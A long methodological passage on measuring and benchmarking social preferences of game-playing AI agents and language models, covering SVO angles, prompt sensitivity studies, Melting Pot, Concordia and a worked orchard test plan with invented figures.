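The first study used 28 agents from students in AI and game theory classes in the United States and Israel. The students took the ring questionnaire without learning its purpose, then each wrote an agent to play against all their classmates' agents. Higher total payoffs meant a better project grade, so even generous students had a reason to write a selfish agent. On the questionnaire, 21 students scored as cooperative and 7 as individualistic.

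Zuckerman and colleagues measured each agent's para-SVO when it played with a partner that moved at random, and compared it with the designer's own SVO angle. The correlation was about 0.4 in the first round, rose to about 0.55 for several rounds, then fell and levelled off. The researchers read the code and found that some students had written special instructions for the first round, which may explain the lower initial correlation.

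They then split the agents by whether para-SVO changed during play. For about 12 agents that ignored history, the correlation with the designer's angle was about 0.6 throughout. For the 16 that used history, it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 depending on the round. This fits the idea that designers pass on their preferences and that adaptation then obscures them, but the groups are very small. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 among 12 agents runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, and for a correlation of 0.4 among 16 agents it runs from about −0.12 to 0.75. These intervals overlap so much that the two groups' correlations may not differ.

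The designer's angle was still useful early in a game. The researchers gave it to Cheng and colleagues' trust-tracking agent, which normally starts with full trust (level 4) in every partner. The informed version instead started at the designer's angle divided by 10, limited to between 0 and 4, so it began at 1.5 with an agent whose designer had scored 15°. The informed version earned more in the early rounds, mainly because individualistic students' agents could no longer exploit it at the start. The two versions' payoffs converged as both learned from play.

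### Behavioural signatures

A random partner can cause errors when the agent being measured adapts, because the partner may by chance make several hostile moves in a row and a prosocial agent may start protecting itself. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore switched to constant-SVO agents, the memoryless opponents described earlier, with angles 10° apart from −90° to 90°. An agent's behavioural signature is a list of its initial angle followed by its para-SVO with each of these 19 partners after the same number of rounds. With all 24 ring questions, a full signature takes 456 series of games.

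The researchers measured signatures for 71 student-written agents, 47 from the United States and 24 from Israel. After 10 rounds, the average para-SVO rose only modestly with the partner's angle, because about 45 of the agents had the same value with every partner. This makes the average misleading, since the other 26 or so agents adapted about 2.7 times as much as it suggests. Most of the averages fell as play went on, and all of them levelled off after about 20 rounds.

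Here is a shortened signature for two invented agents, one steady and one reciprocating:

| | Steady agent | Reciprocating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial angle | 20° | 40° |
| With a −90° partner | 20° | −15° |
| With a −40° partner | 20° | −5° |
| With a 0° partner | 20° | 10° |
| With a 20° partner | 20° | 20° |
| With a 40° partner | 20° | 45° |
| With a 90° partner | 20° | 65° |

Both agents average 20° across the six partners, but they play the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. A constant-SVO agent cooperates in that game when its angle is above 23.2°. An agent playing at the steady agent's angle therefore defects against everyone, while one playing at the reciprocating agent's angles cooperates with the two most generous partners.

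Zuckerman and colleagues used signatures to predict how much two agents would earn from each other. They replaced each agent with a constant-SVO agent and calculated what that pair would earn. The simple version of the method uses the two agents' initial angles. The fuller version uses each agent's para-SVO with a partner at the other agent's initial angle.

If the two invented agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, their initial angles predict that the reciprocating agent will cooperate and earn 0 points a round, while the steady one will defect and earn 5. Their signatures predict that both will play as 20° agents and defect, earning 1 point each per round. For two reciprocating agents, the initial angles and the signatures both predict mutual cooperation.

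The researchers tested the method on every pairing of the 71 real agents over 100 rounds. Predictions from initial angles had a mean squared error of 0.289, or a typical error of about 0.54 points on an average payoff of about 5.5. Predictions from the signatures were more accurate, and they improved as more rounds were played before measurement, up to about 20. Initial angles probably did so well because most agents didn't adapt.

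The method is likely to be weakest when both agents adapt. If the reciprocating agent above meets another adaptive agent that starts at 0°, the method assigns the reciprocating agent 10° for the whole game. But the other agent might become friendlier after a few generous moves, and the two could keep adjusting to each other. To find out where such a pair will settle, an evaluator has to let them play.

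### Learning about a partner and caring about it

Trained agents can also vary their behaviour while their reward stays the same. Madhushani and colleagues' Stag Hunt agents, rewarded only for their own points, learned to treat cooperators and defectors differently. They need not have cared more about some than others to do so.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents in which the evaluator can adjust prediction and concern separately. The agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent keeps a model of its surroundings and chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this study, that mostly amounts to maximising a weighted payoff:

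(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

This is the linear formula with weights that sum to one, so λ = 0.6 corresponds to an SVO angle of 56.3°. A separate module predicts the partner's next move. The learning version keeps many candidate estimates of the partner's inclination to cooperate, reciprocity, consistency and λ. After each round, it gives more weight to the estimates that predicted the partner's move well. The learning agents also get a small bonus for actions likely to reveal more about the partner's λ.

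The researchers compared three kinds of agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with 25 runs for each pairing. Pairs of selfish agents (λ = 0) never reached mutual cooperation, with or without the learning module. Pairs with λ = 0.6 and the module cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. When one of these agents met a selfish partner, it kept cooperating and scored about 5 points a round less than its partner.

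Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner is separable from valuing its payoff, and that only valuing it produces cooperation in these games. The distinction is sound, but this comparison is an easy test of it. The agents looked only one move ahead, and at these values of λ the best move in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same whatever the agent believes its partner will do, so better predictions could not help. The Stag Hunt would have been a harder test, because the best move there depends on those beliefs.

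Agents near the threshold are more informative. With λ fixed at 0.3, or 23.2°, an agent that looked one move ahead cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner in 47% of rounds. Looking two moves ahead raised this to 95%, because the agent could foresee its partner copying its move. With the other scripted partners, looking further ahead did not change cooperation much. When two agents with λ = 0.3 played each other, mutual cooperation fell from 19.5% to 14.1% if one of them looked three moves ahead instead of one. An evaluator who inferred preferences from these cooperation rates would have assigned different angles to agents with the same λ.

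An agent's preference can also appear to depend on history when only its beliefs are changing. In pairs with λ = 0.35 and the learning module, an agent cooperated 67% of the time after it had cooperated twice and 47% after it had defected twice. Without the module, such gaps were at most about 7 percentage points. The agents' concern for each other was fixed throughout, so the larger gap came from their predictions.

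The exact λ at which cooperation begins is less certain. Two experiments appear to test the same pairing, an agent at λ = 0.2 without learning and a partner at λ = 0.7, but mutual cooperation was 49% in one and 1.8% in the other. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than the location of this threshold.

### When wording changes how much a model gives

Language models may respond to how a game is described as well as to their partner. The Dictator Game is a good test for this because the model doesn't have to predict what its partner will do.

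In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the game on eight models, all now old. They tried eight system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), eight amounts and eight units, changing one at a time. They asked each question in 10 neutral wordings and repeated each wording 10 times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition.

Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis cited by Einwiller and colleagues. One-line prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's product and the one from xAI's Grok both made several models noticeably more generous, but Anthropic's prompt for Claude had little effect. It isn't clear how many models changed, because the researchers list DeepSeek's model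 and Llama among those affected but also describe each as stable.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was especially erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which no preference over payoffs can explain, because the two mean the same thing. It also tended to give a larger share when the amount was larger, the reverse of what people do. This effect is harder to interpret, because a person could reasonably feel differently about $10 and $10 million.

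Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout, but it may have been giving "half" as a default answer rather than showing a preference for equality. An evaluator could check by giving the model $10, with the recipient getting $4 for every dollar the model gives. A model that prefers equal shares would give $2, leaving both with $8. One that maximizes the total would give all $10, and one that always answers "half" would give $5.

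### Persona layout, game wording and memory format

Layout can have even larger effects in repeated games. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical language-model agents play a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They wrote it in three layouts, as plain sentences, a bulleted list and a table.

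GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain persona and 23.0% with the bulleted one. In separate experiments, the researchers changed how the prompt described the game and how it presented past rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

| Model | Persona layout | Game wording | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
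| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

All the differences between persona layouts were statistically significant. The differences between game wordings were significant for every model except Gemini, and those between memory formats were significant only for GPT-5.2. The game wordings included a standard one, a moral one that described defection as exploiting the other person, and one that stressed risk. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more with the moral wording than with the standard one.

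That last figure is also inconsistent with the persona experiment. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard wording, yet with the same plain persona it cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment. The prompts may have differed in some other way, or the model's behaviour may have varied between batches of runs.

The bulleted list may not have changed GPT-5.2's preference. All three layouts told it to maximise its own payoff, and cooperating with a partner that responds is a good way to do that. The bulleted pairs earned 1.48 points a round less per player than the plain ones, perhaps because they pursued the same goal less skilfully or expected less cooperation from each other. The layouts also weren't perfectly equivalent, since the bulleted list gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line. Whatever the cause,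 an evaluator who had used this persona for a selfish opponent would have got two very different opponents from almost the same instructions.

### What self-play can hide

When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, cooperation rates with the plain and tabular personas differed by only 1.2 points. Against four scripted partners (tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects), the rates differed by 59 points on average.

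*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper based on the same simulations, helps explain why. It reports that with a partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the tabular persona than with the plain one. Against that partner, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in practically every round with the plain persona and defected in practically every round with the tabular one.

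Yet the tabular version cooperated with its copy about 97% of the time. Even if all its defections had come in the first round, it would have defected in that round in at most 30% of those games, whereas it almost always did so against the scripted cooperator. It had no history in the first round to tell the two partners apart, so the prompts probably explain the difference. For instance, they label a scripted partner "Opponent" and a copy "Other agent" in the record of past rounds. An evaluator comparing how a model treats two partners should use the same label for both.

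A change of persona can also have a larger effect when a model plays a copy of itself. Switching GPT-5.2 from the plain persona to the bulleted one changed cooperation by 27 points on average with the scripted partners and by 75 points with a copy, plausibly because the copy changes too and each one's defections give the other a reason to defect. For DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was smaller with a copy than with scripted partners, so an evaluator can't predict the effect in one setting from the effect in the other.

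In a larger group, an agent may change whom it favours while its overall behaviour looks the same. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, and wrote the personas either as bullets or as prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7% of matched decisions, but picked the same person to interact with in only 55.1%. Part of this mismatch may be randomness, since the researchers don't report how often two runs with the same format agree. Prose personas raised the share of interactions with people of a different opinion by 5.2 percentage points, which is clearer evidence of a shift. An evaluator who logged only how often an agent helps others would miss a similar shift in whom it helps.

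Evaluators can also vary the language of the game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and report that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Translation is a cleaner check than scaling the payoffs, because scaling can also change how random an agent's choices are. The direction of their results needs careful interpretation, because the text calls Option A defection while the payoff matrix makes it the cooperative choice.

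### Reporting a response curve

An evaluator who suspects that an agent's preference depends on context should report a response curve instead of a single angle. The curve shows the agent's measured angle with each of several partners, like a shortened behavioural signature. If the curve is flat within its error bars, a single angle is a fair summary. If it rises, the evaluator can report the angle at each end and the point where the curve crosses a threshold that matters in the planned game.

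With language models, the evaluator should measure the whole curve several times, changing only features that ought not to matter, such as layout, synonyms and option order. Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish changes relevant to the claim under test from changes that only affect how the simulation presents it. Suppose a model's angle rises by 40° between the most hostile partner and the most generous one. If switching from bullets to prose moves the curve by 5°, the model is clearly responding to its partner. If the switch moves the curve by 50°, the evaluator can report how the model behaved with each prompt but can't say much about its preference.

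The evaluator should also measure the curve at several points in an episode, such as before play begins, after the first round, after about 5 rounds, after 20 and near the end. The first measurement alone could reflect a hard-coded opening move like those in the students' agents. Those agents settled within 20 rounds, but a language model or a learning agent may take more or less time, so the evaluator should keep measuring until two successive curves agree.

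At each point, it helps to present some questions as ordinary rounds and others as an announced final round. An agent has no strategic reason to be generous in a final round, so the gap between the two sets of answers roughly shows how much of its generosity is meant to encourage later cooperation. Huynh and colleagues found that language models tended to defect more as the end of a game approached, as a strategic cooperator would.

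### Resetting memory and tracing drift

Every probe should start from a saved copy of the same moment. If the agent answers a ring question in round 6 and keeps playing, its answer and the partner's reaction become part of the history, so the earlier probe has already influenced the agent when it is probed again after round 20. With a language model, the evaluator can copy the conversation up to round 5, add one question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. With a trained network, the evaluator saves the network's internal memory and restores it before each question. If the agent runs on another company's servers and keeps notes between sessions, the evaluator may have to start a fresh episode for every question.

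Sometimes cooperation falls during an episode and the log doesn't show which player changed first. For example, a focal agent and a language-model opponent might cooperate in 80% of early rounds and 45% of late ones. The evaluator can take saved copies of both from the start and from round 50, and give all four copies the same probe questions with the same scripted partners. If the focal agent's SVO angle is 40° both times while the opponent's falls from 45° to 15°, the opponent changed, and the evaluator shouldn't count the lost cooperation against the focal agent. A constant-SVO opponent avoids this problem because it has no memory and can't drift.

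The angle of an opponent built to reciprocate may drop from 45° to 15° because the focal agent cheated it, which is the response the evaluator intended rather than drift. To check whether this is the cause, the evaluator can have a script repeat the focal agent's moves against a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy's angle falls by the same amount, the opponent is still following its original response curve. If the copy stays near 45°, something other than the focal agent's moves changed the opponent, such as the length of the conversation or something the focal agent wrote in it.

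## Choosing the set of opponents, running the test and reading the scores

An evaluator who has several accepted opponents still has to choose which ones to include in the test, how many to put in a group, and which payoffs to compare.

### Spacing the angles

The simplest set is an even grid of angles, such as −30°, 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. It suits a game whose thresholds nobody can calculate, and it makes a behavioural signature easy to plot. In the three matrix games used earlier, however, all but the 0° opponent are at or within 4° of a threshold, so small errors in training could change how they play.

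An evaluator who knows the thresholds can instead place each opponent well inside a region. Angles of −40°, 0°, 24°, 48° and 77° cover the same five regions, and each is more than 9° from the nearest threshold. Some of these opponents still play alike in one game. For example, the 48° and 77° opponents play alike in the Prisoner's Dilemma but differently in Chicken.

### Picking a varied set from many candidates

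In larger games, opponents with the same angle can differ in style, for example in which jobs they do first. Researchers who train agents to work with strangers have developed ways to generate many styles and keep a varied selection. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, hidden-utility self-play, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a score for delivering soups. In one kitchen, tomato soup took many more steps than onion soup, so training partners that learned from the game's score all cooked onions. When an agent trained with them played with a partner who preferred tomatoes, it added onions and spoiled the partner's soups.

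Hidden-utility self-play gives the training partner a private reward made of random weights on game events, such as picking up an onion. The other player still learns from the shared score. Yu and colleagues trained many such partners, each with its own weights. They then removed near-duplicates by starting with one partner at random and repeatedly adding the one whose event counts differed most from those already chosen. They trained a new agent with a pool in which half the partners came from this process. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pots, the new agent averaged 277.9 points, while the best of three rival methods averaged 23.3.

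Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, used a similar idea to build test partners. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without practice. The procedure has six steps:

1. List events that a program can count, and draw random weights for a few of them. The partner's reward is the game's score plus the weighted event counts.
2. Train a partner on this reward alongside a player that receives only the game's score. That player becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
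3. Repeat this for many sets of weights, and record how often each best response triggers each event.
4. Measure the similarity of every two best responses by multiplying their counts event by event and adding up the results.
5. Select a varied subset with a determinantal point process.
6. Add an earlier, weaker copy of each selected partner, one that earns about half as much with the same best response.

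A determinantal point process draws random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. The probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities, which shrinks towards zero as the items become more alike. For two items with similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant is 1 − s². This is 0.96 when s = 0.2 and about 0.10 when s = 0.95, so the process is nearly ten times as likely to draw the dissimilar pair. Wang and colleagues draw many subsets and keep the one with the largest determinant.

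This calculation limits how many partners the evaluator can select. If the evaluator counts only six kinds of event, every subset of seven or more partners has a determinant of zero, so the method can't rank those subsets.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their test partners gave realistic results by having people play with agents from five training methods in two kitchens. In one kitchen, the test partners ranked the five methods exactly as human partners did, a correlation of 1.00. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.60 for partners trained to imitate people and 0.10 for ordinary self-play partners. In the other kitchen, it was 0.90 for both the test partners and the partners trained to imitate people. With only five methods to rank, some of this agreement could be due to chance.

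### What variety leaves uncontrolled

These methods control how varied the opponents are and, through the weaker copies, how skilled they are, but they don't set a social preference. Both cooks in Overcooked receive the same score, so a higher score increases the reward of a linear opponent at any angle between −45° and 90°. A partner that prefers tomatoes is no more generous or selfish than one that prefers onions. Wang and colleagues also keep the game's score in every partner's reward to prevent sabotage, which rules out the hostile opponents that a test of social behaviour needs.

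Selecting opponents by best response can also remove ones the test needs. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player's best response to either an altruist or a competitor is to defect. A method that compares opponents only by the best responses to them would treat these two as duplicates and might drop one, although the purpose of the test is to compare how an agent treats them. The method makes sense in Overcooked, where two partners who look different may need the same help.

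An evaluator can keep the useful parts of the procedure but draw random preference weights, such as the weights on a partner's payoff when ahead and when behind, instead of event weights. The evaluator then discards opponents that fail the acceptance check and sorts the rest by the region their angle falls in. Within each region, a determinantal point process selects a varied set based on the opponents' own event counts. The final set varies in angle between regions in a known way, and includes different styles within each region.

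### Held-out opponents, residents and visitors

An opponent is held out if the focal agent has never trained with it. Melting Pot holds out all its background players, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250 test scenarios built from over 50 games. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority, and the test is whether a newcomer recognises and follows local habits. Leibo and colleagues explain why both modes are needed using the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or common on the road.

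One of the games, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 players who plant berries in three colours. The berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, but each player earns more from its favourite. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green, and the four do best by planting green too. In another, the twelve plant red, so the four don't need to adjust. An evaluator who ran only the red scenario couldn't tell an adaptable agent from one that always plants its favourite colour.

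Some background players have to respond to what others do. Melting Pot's bot for Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning. It was first trained on separate behaviours, each with its own reward, and a short script then switches between them. This is a practical way to build a conditional cooperator when the game is too large to write a complete rule by hand.

Leibo and colleagues also ran a test with no background players, in which copies of one policy controlled every player. In a chemistry game, one training method did well in self-play and with strangers but poorly in this test, because some of its agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

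### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues extended the use of resident and visitor groups to language-model agents in their 2024 contest. Participants all used Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is now an old model, and wrote the code around it, such as its prompts and memory. The five settings included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and organising a strike.

The background players included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In the strike, a naive altruist could stop work whatever the others do, which lets the focal agent keep earning wages while somebody else takes the risk. A stubborn worker could refuse to strike whatever anyone says, which tests whether the focal agent recognises that persuasion won't work. A conditional cooperator could strike once enough others have joined, so the focal agent can win it over by striking first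 or persuading others to strike.

The contest attracted 197 people, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. During development, teams could test an agent on public scenarios once a day. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios. Scores run from 0, the lowest each scenario allows, to 1, the highest. The average was 0.426, although agents averaged close to 0.9 in the easiest scenario. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

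The organisers ranked entries by Elo, a rating based on which agent does better in each comparison. The top five and the baseline then played one another in a final.

| Rank in first round | First-round Elo | Elo in final | Rank in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1588 | 1433 | 6 |
| 2 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| 3 | 1566 | 1476 | 4 |
| 4 | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| 5 | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| 16 (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 |

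The first-round leader finished below the baseline in the final. Its first-round lead was small. Only 26 points separated the top five, and under the usual Elo formula a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. In the final it was 128 points behind the winner, which means winning about 32%. The other players also changed between rounds, from agents the organisers had written to other strong entries, and an agent that does well with one group may not do well with the other. The results also depended on the ranking method. When Smith and colleagues recalculated the first round in four other ways, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th.

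*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has six current language models play one another in every combination across four social dilemmas, without scripted background players. All six always defected in the single-round games. Repeating a game encouraged cooperation, but much of that cooperation disappeared when the co-players varied. Because the opponents have no assigned preferences, the benchmark measures how the models fare with each other but can't isolate how one model treats generous or hostile opponents.

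### A worked test plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare four focal agents in a four-player orchard game similar to Clean Up. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each player earns 60 points an episode if all four share the upkeep, and 20 if nobody does any.

The evaluator uses trial training to find where behaviour changes, then chooses opponents at −40°, 0°, 25°, 50° and 75°. The 25° opponents do upkeep only while somebody else does. Each opponent comes in a skilled version and a less skilled one, saved earlier in training. The test uses visitor groups of one focal agent and three opponents, and resident groups of three copies of the focal agent and one opponent. The five angles, two skill levels and two group types make 20 conditions.

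The evaluator trains four opponents at each angle from different seeds. A visitor group uses three of the four and a resident group uses one, so each has four possible line-ups. Each focal agent also comes from five training runs. For a language model, five wordings of the prompt could replace these runs. With 10 episodes for every combination, the test takes 20 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 4,000 episodes per focal agent, or 16,000 for all four focal agents.

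Here are the results for visitor groups with skilled opponents. Each cell gives the focal agent's payoff followed by the average payoff of its three opponents.

| Focal agent | −40° | 0° | 25° | 50° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | 18 / 20 | 22 / 21 | 45 / 30 | 75 / 40 | 90 / 42 |
| Giver | 5 / 32 | 10 / 35 | 40 / 52 | 58 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Loner | 18 / 20 | 21 / 20 | 24 / 23 | 31 / 34 | 36 / 41 |
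| Adapter | 17 / 21 | 20 / 21 | 55 / 57 | 58 / 60 | 60 / 60 |

The next table shows these payoffs averaged over the five angles, and the share of time each agent spent on upkeep with the least and most friendly opponents.

| Focal agent | Own payoff | Opponents' payoff | Group total | Upkeep with −40° | Upkeep with 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | 50.0 | 30.6 | 141.8 | 3% | 3% |
| Giver | 34.6 | 47.8 | 178.0 | 30% | 30% |
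| Loner | 26.0 | 27.6 | 108.8 | 2% | 10% |
| Adapter | 42.0 | 43.8 | 173.4 | 5% | 25% |

The Taker exploits altruists. With the 75° opponents, it earns 90 and they earn 42, although everyone could have earned 60. Competitors exploit the Giver, earning 32 each while it earns only 5.

The Loner misses available cooperation, which becomes clear when its score is compared with the Adapter's. With the 25° opponents, the Loner earns 24, while the Adapter earns 55 and also leaves the opponents better off. Low payoffs on both sides can also mean that an agent lacks skill, so the evaluator should check that the Loner can do upkeep when it plays alone.

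Payoffs alone can't show whether an agent treats everyone alike. The Taker spends 3% of its time on upkeep whoever it plays with, so its payoff ranges from 18 to 90 only because its opponents behave differently. The Giver also treats everyone alike, spending 30% of its time on upkeep. Only the Adapter and, to a lesser degree, the Loner change what they do depending on the opponent.

The Taker does worse than the Adapter in resident groups. Three Takers with one altruistic 75° opponent earn 26 each, and the opponent earns only 6, because one player can't look after the orchard alone. Three Adapters and the same opponent all earn 60. An evaluator who ran only visitor groups would have ranked the Taker first.

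The less skilled opponents help separate reactions to selfishness from reactions to clumsiness. When the Adapter plays with less skilled 50° opponents, its payoff falls from 58 to 35. Some loss is unavoidable because the group gets less work done. But if the Adapter also cuts its upkeep from 25% to 8%, it is treating clumsy partners as if they were selfish, which could matter a lot with human partners.

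### Which payoffs to report

Melting Pot's main score is the average payoff of the focal agents. In the example, that score ranks the Taker first because it rewards exploitation. Ranking by group total puts the Giver ahead of the Adapter, but all of the Giver's lead comes from the −40° and 0° opponents, whose payoffs it raises by working for them. Either score alone favours an agent with an obvious fault, so it makes sense to report the focal agent's payoff, the opponents' payoff and the group total for each angle. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the group total is zero and the evaluator can leave it out.

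Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background players' average payoff, and how equal their payoffs are, as a sign of how an agent might affect people. Agents trained on the group's reward usually left the background players better off. In Chicken, these agents greatly raised the background players' payoffs but made them slightly less equal, which an average would not show. The payoffs probably became less equal because not every background player found a cooperative agent to exploit.

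### Normalised scores

Raw payoffs are hard to compare across scenarios, since 40 points may be excellent with competitors and poor with altruists. Melting Pot rescales them:

score = (agent's payoff − lowest payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The lowest payoff, which scores 0, usually belongs to an agent that acts at random. The highest, which scores 1, usually belongs to an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. Both depend on which agents the evaluator compares, so adding an agent can change the other agents' scores. If three agents earn 20, 30 and 40, they score 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth agent joins and earns 0, the scores of the first two rise to 0.5 and 0.75, even though their payoffs haven't changed.

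The reference agents can also make scores misleading. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that the random agent did so badly in Coins that every trained agent looked strong, although none had learned to cooperate. To illustrate with invented figures, if the random agent gets −90 and the best agent gets 10, an agent that gets 0 has a normalized score of 0.90. In other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In several cooking games, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

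A selfish exploiter can be a poor upper limit even when its training succeeds. In the orchard example, suppose the random agent earns 10 with the 75° opponents and the exploiter earns 95. The Taker then scores 0.94, while the Adapter, which shares the work and the apples, scores 0.59. The score reflects both how well an agent plays and how much it takes from generous partners. Leibo and colleagues also found exploiters that failed in games that require cooperation, and suggested training them on a reward that the focal group shares. For a test of social behaviour, the evaluator could report the upper limit from an exploiter trained this way alongside the selfish one.

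Scaling scores to a fixed range keeps them from shifting whenever a new agent joins. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of a Melting Pot contest, used the range set by the original baselines, so an agent can score above 1 or below 0. The Concordia contest used each scenario's theoretical limits, which may be out of reach with a stubborn partner. An average of 0.426 could therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

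ZSC-Eval divides the agent's payoff by what the best response earns with the same partner. This works in Overcooked, where scores aren't negative and both players share them. In a social dilemma, dividing this way would have the same bias as the exploiter, because the best response to an altruist is often to take advantage of it. ZSC-Eval also averages only the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of extreme partners. An evaluator studying social preferences should avoid this step, because it may discard results from the most hostile and most generous opponents.

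### Leaks, seeds and unfamiliar partners

Holding out the opponents doesn't help if information about them reaches the developers. Several Concordia participants said their agents scored much better on the development scenarios than in the evaluation, which suggests they had tuned the agents to those public scenarios. The organisers have published the code for the scenarios and the entries, so newer language models may have been trained on it.

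An evaluator can keep a private set of opponents built the same way as the public set. Private opponents at 22° and 52°, trained from new seeds, should play much like public ones at 25° and 50° if no threshold lies between the two angles in each pair. A focal agent that does well with the public set but clearly worse with the private one has probably learned to play with those particular public opponents. The evaluator needs to limit how often developers see private scores, since repeated feedback leaks information about the private set.

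Running more episodes can't make up for too few training runs. In the orchard plan, the Adapter's 200 episodes in each condition come from only five training runs. If its average payoff varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval is about 7.5 points either side of the average, even with unlimited episodes. The 2-point gap between the Adapter and the Taker with the 0° opponents would then be too small to show a real difference. *Melting Pot 2.0* used only three runs per method, so small differences in its results should be treated with the same caution.

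The opponents may also differ from the partners an agent meets in use. Yu and colleagues tested their agents with models that imitate people, and in two of three onion-only kitchens hidden-utility self-play did about as well as the best competing method. The twelvefold difference appeared only with the scripted tomato cook. The imitation models reproduced only a narrow part of what people did, so a test that relied on them would have missed the difference.

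If the evaluator knows roughly who the agent will meet, they should weight the averages to match. Suppose 10% of future partners resemble the −40° opponents, 30% the 0° ones, 40% the 25° ones, 15% the 50° ones and 5% the 75° ones. The Taker's average payoff then falls from 50.0 to 42.2, while the Adapter's falls only from 42.0 to 41.4. Most of the Taker's lead came from giving altruists the same weight as the other opponents.

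### Worst-case or typical opponents

Some evaluators may prefer to judge an agent by its worst result. An average can hide a serious weakness, and once an agent is widely used, people who discover how to exploit it will seek it out. Competitors may make up 10% of the partners in a test but most of the partners who matter a year later. The Giver, for example, has a respectable average score but would quickly be exploited.

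However, the most damaging opponent tends to hurt every agent, so its scores do little to distinguish them. With the −40° opponents, the Taker and the Loner both earn 18 and the Adapter earns 17. Ranking by the worst case would put the Loner level with the Taker and ahead of the Adapter, even though the Loner hardly cooperates with anyone. Training an opponent purely to lower the focal agent's payoff has the same problem, and the opponent may also win by exploiting a flaw in the game that no real partner would find.

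Typical opponents are the better basis for a general comparison, with the result for each angle shown separately so that a weakness doesn't get lost in the average. A worst-case limit makes more sense as an extra condition when a single bad episode would do serious harm, as with an agent that spends its owner's money. The evaluator can set the limit in advance, for example by requiring at least 15 points with every opponent that has passed the acceptance check. The Giver would fail, and the evaluator could then compare the other three on how they treat everyone else.
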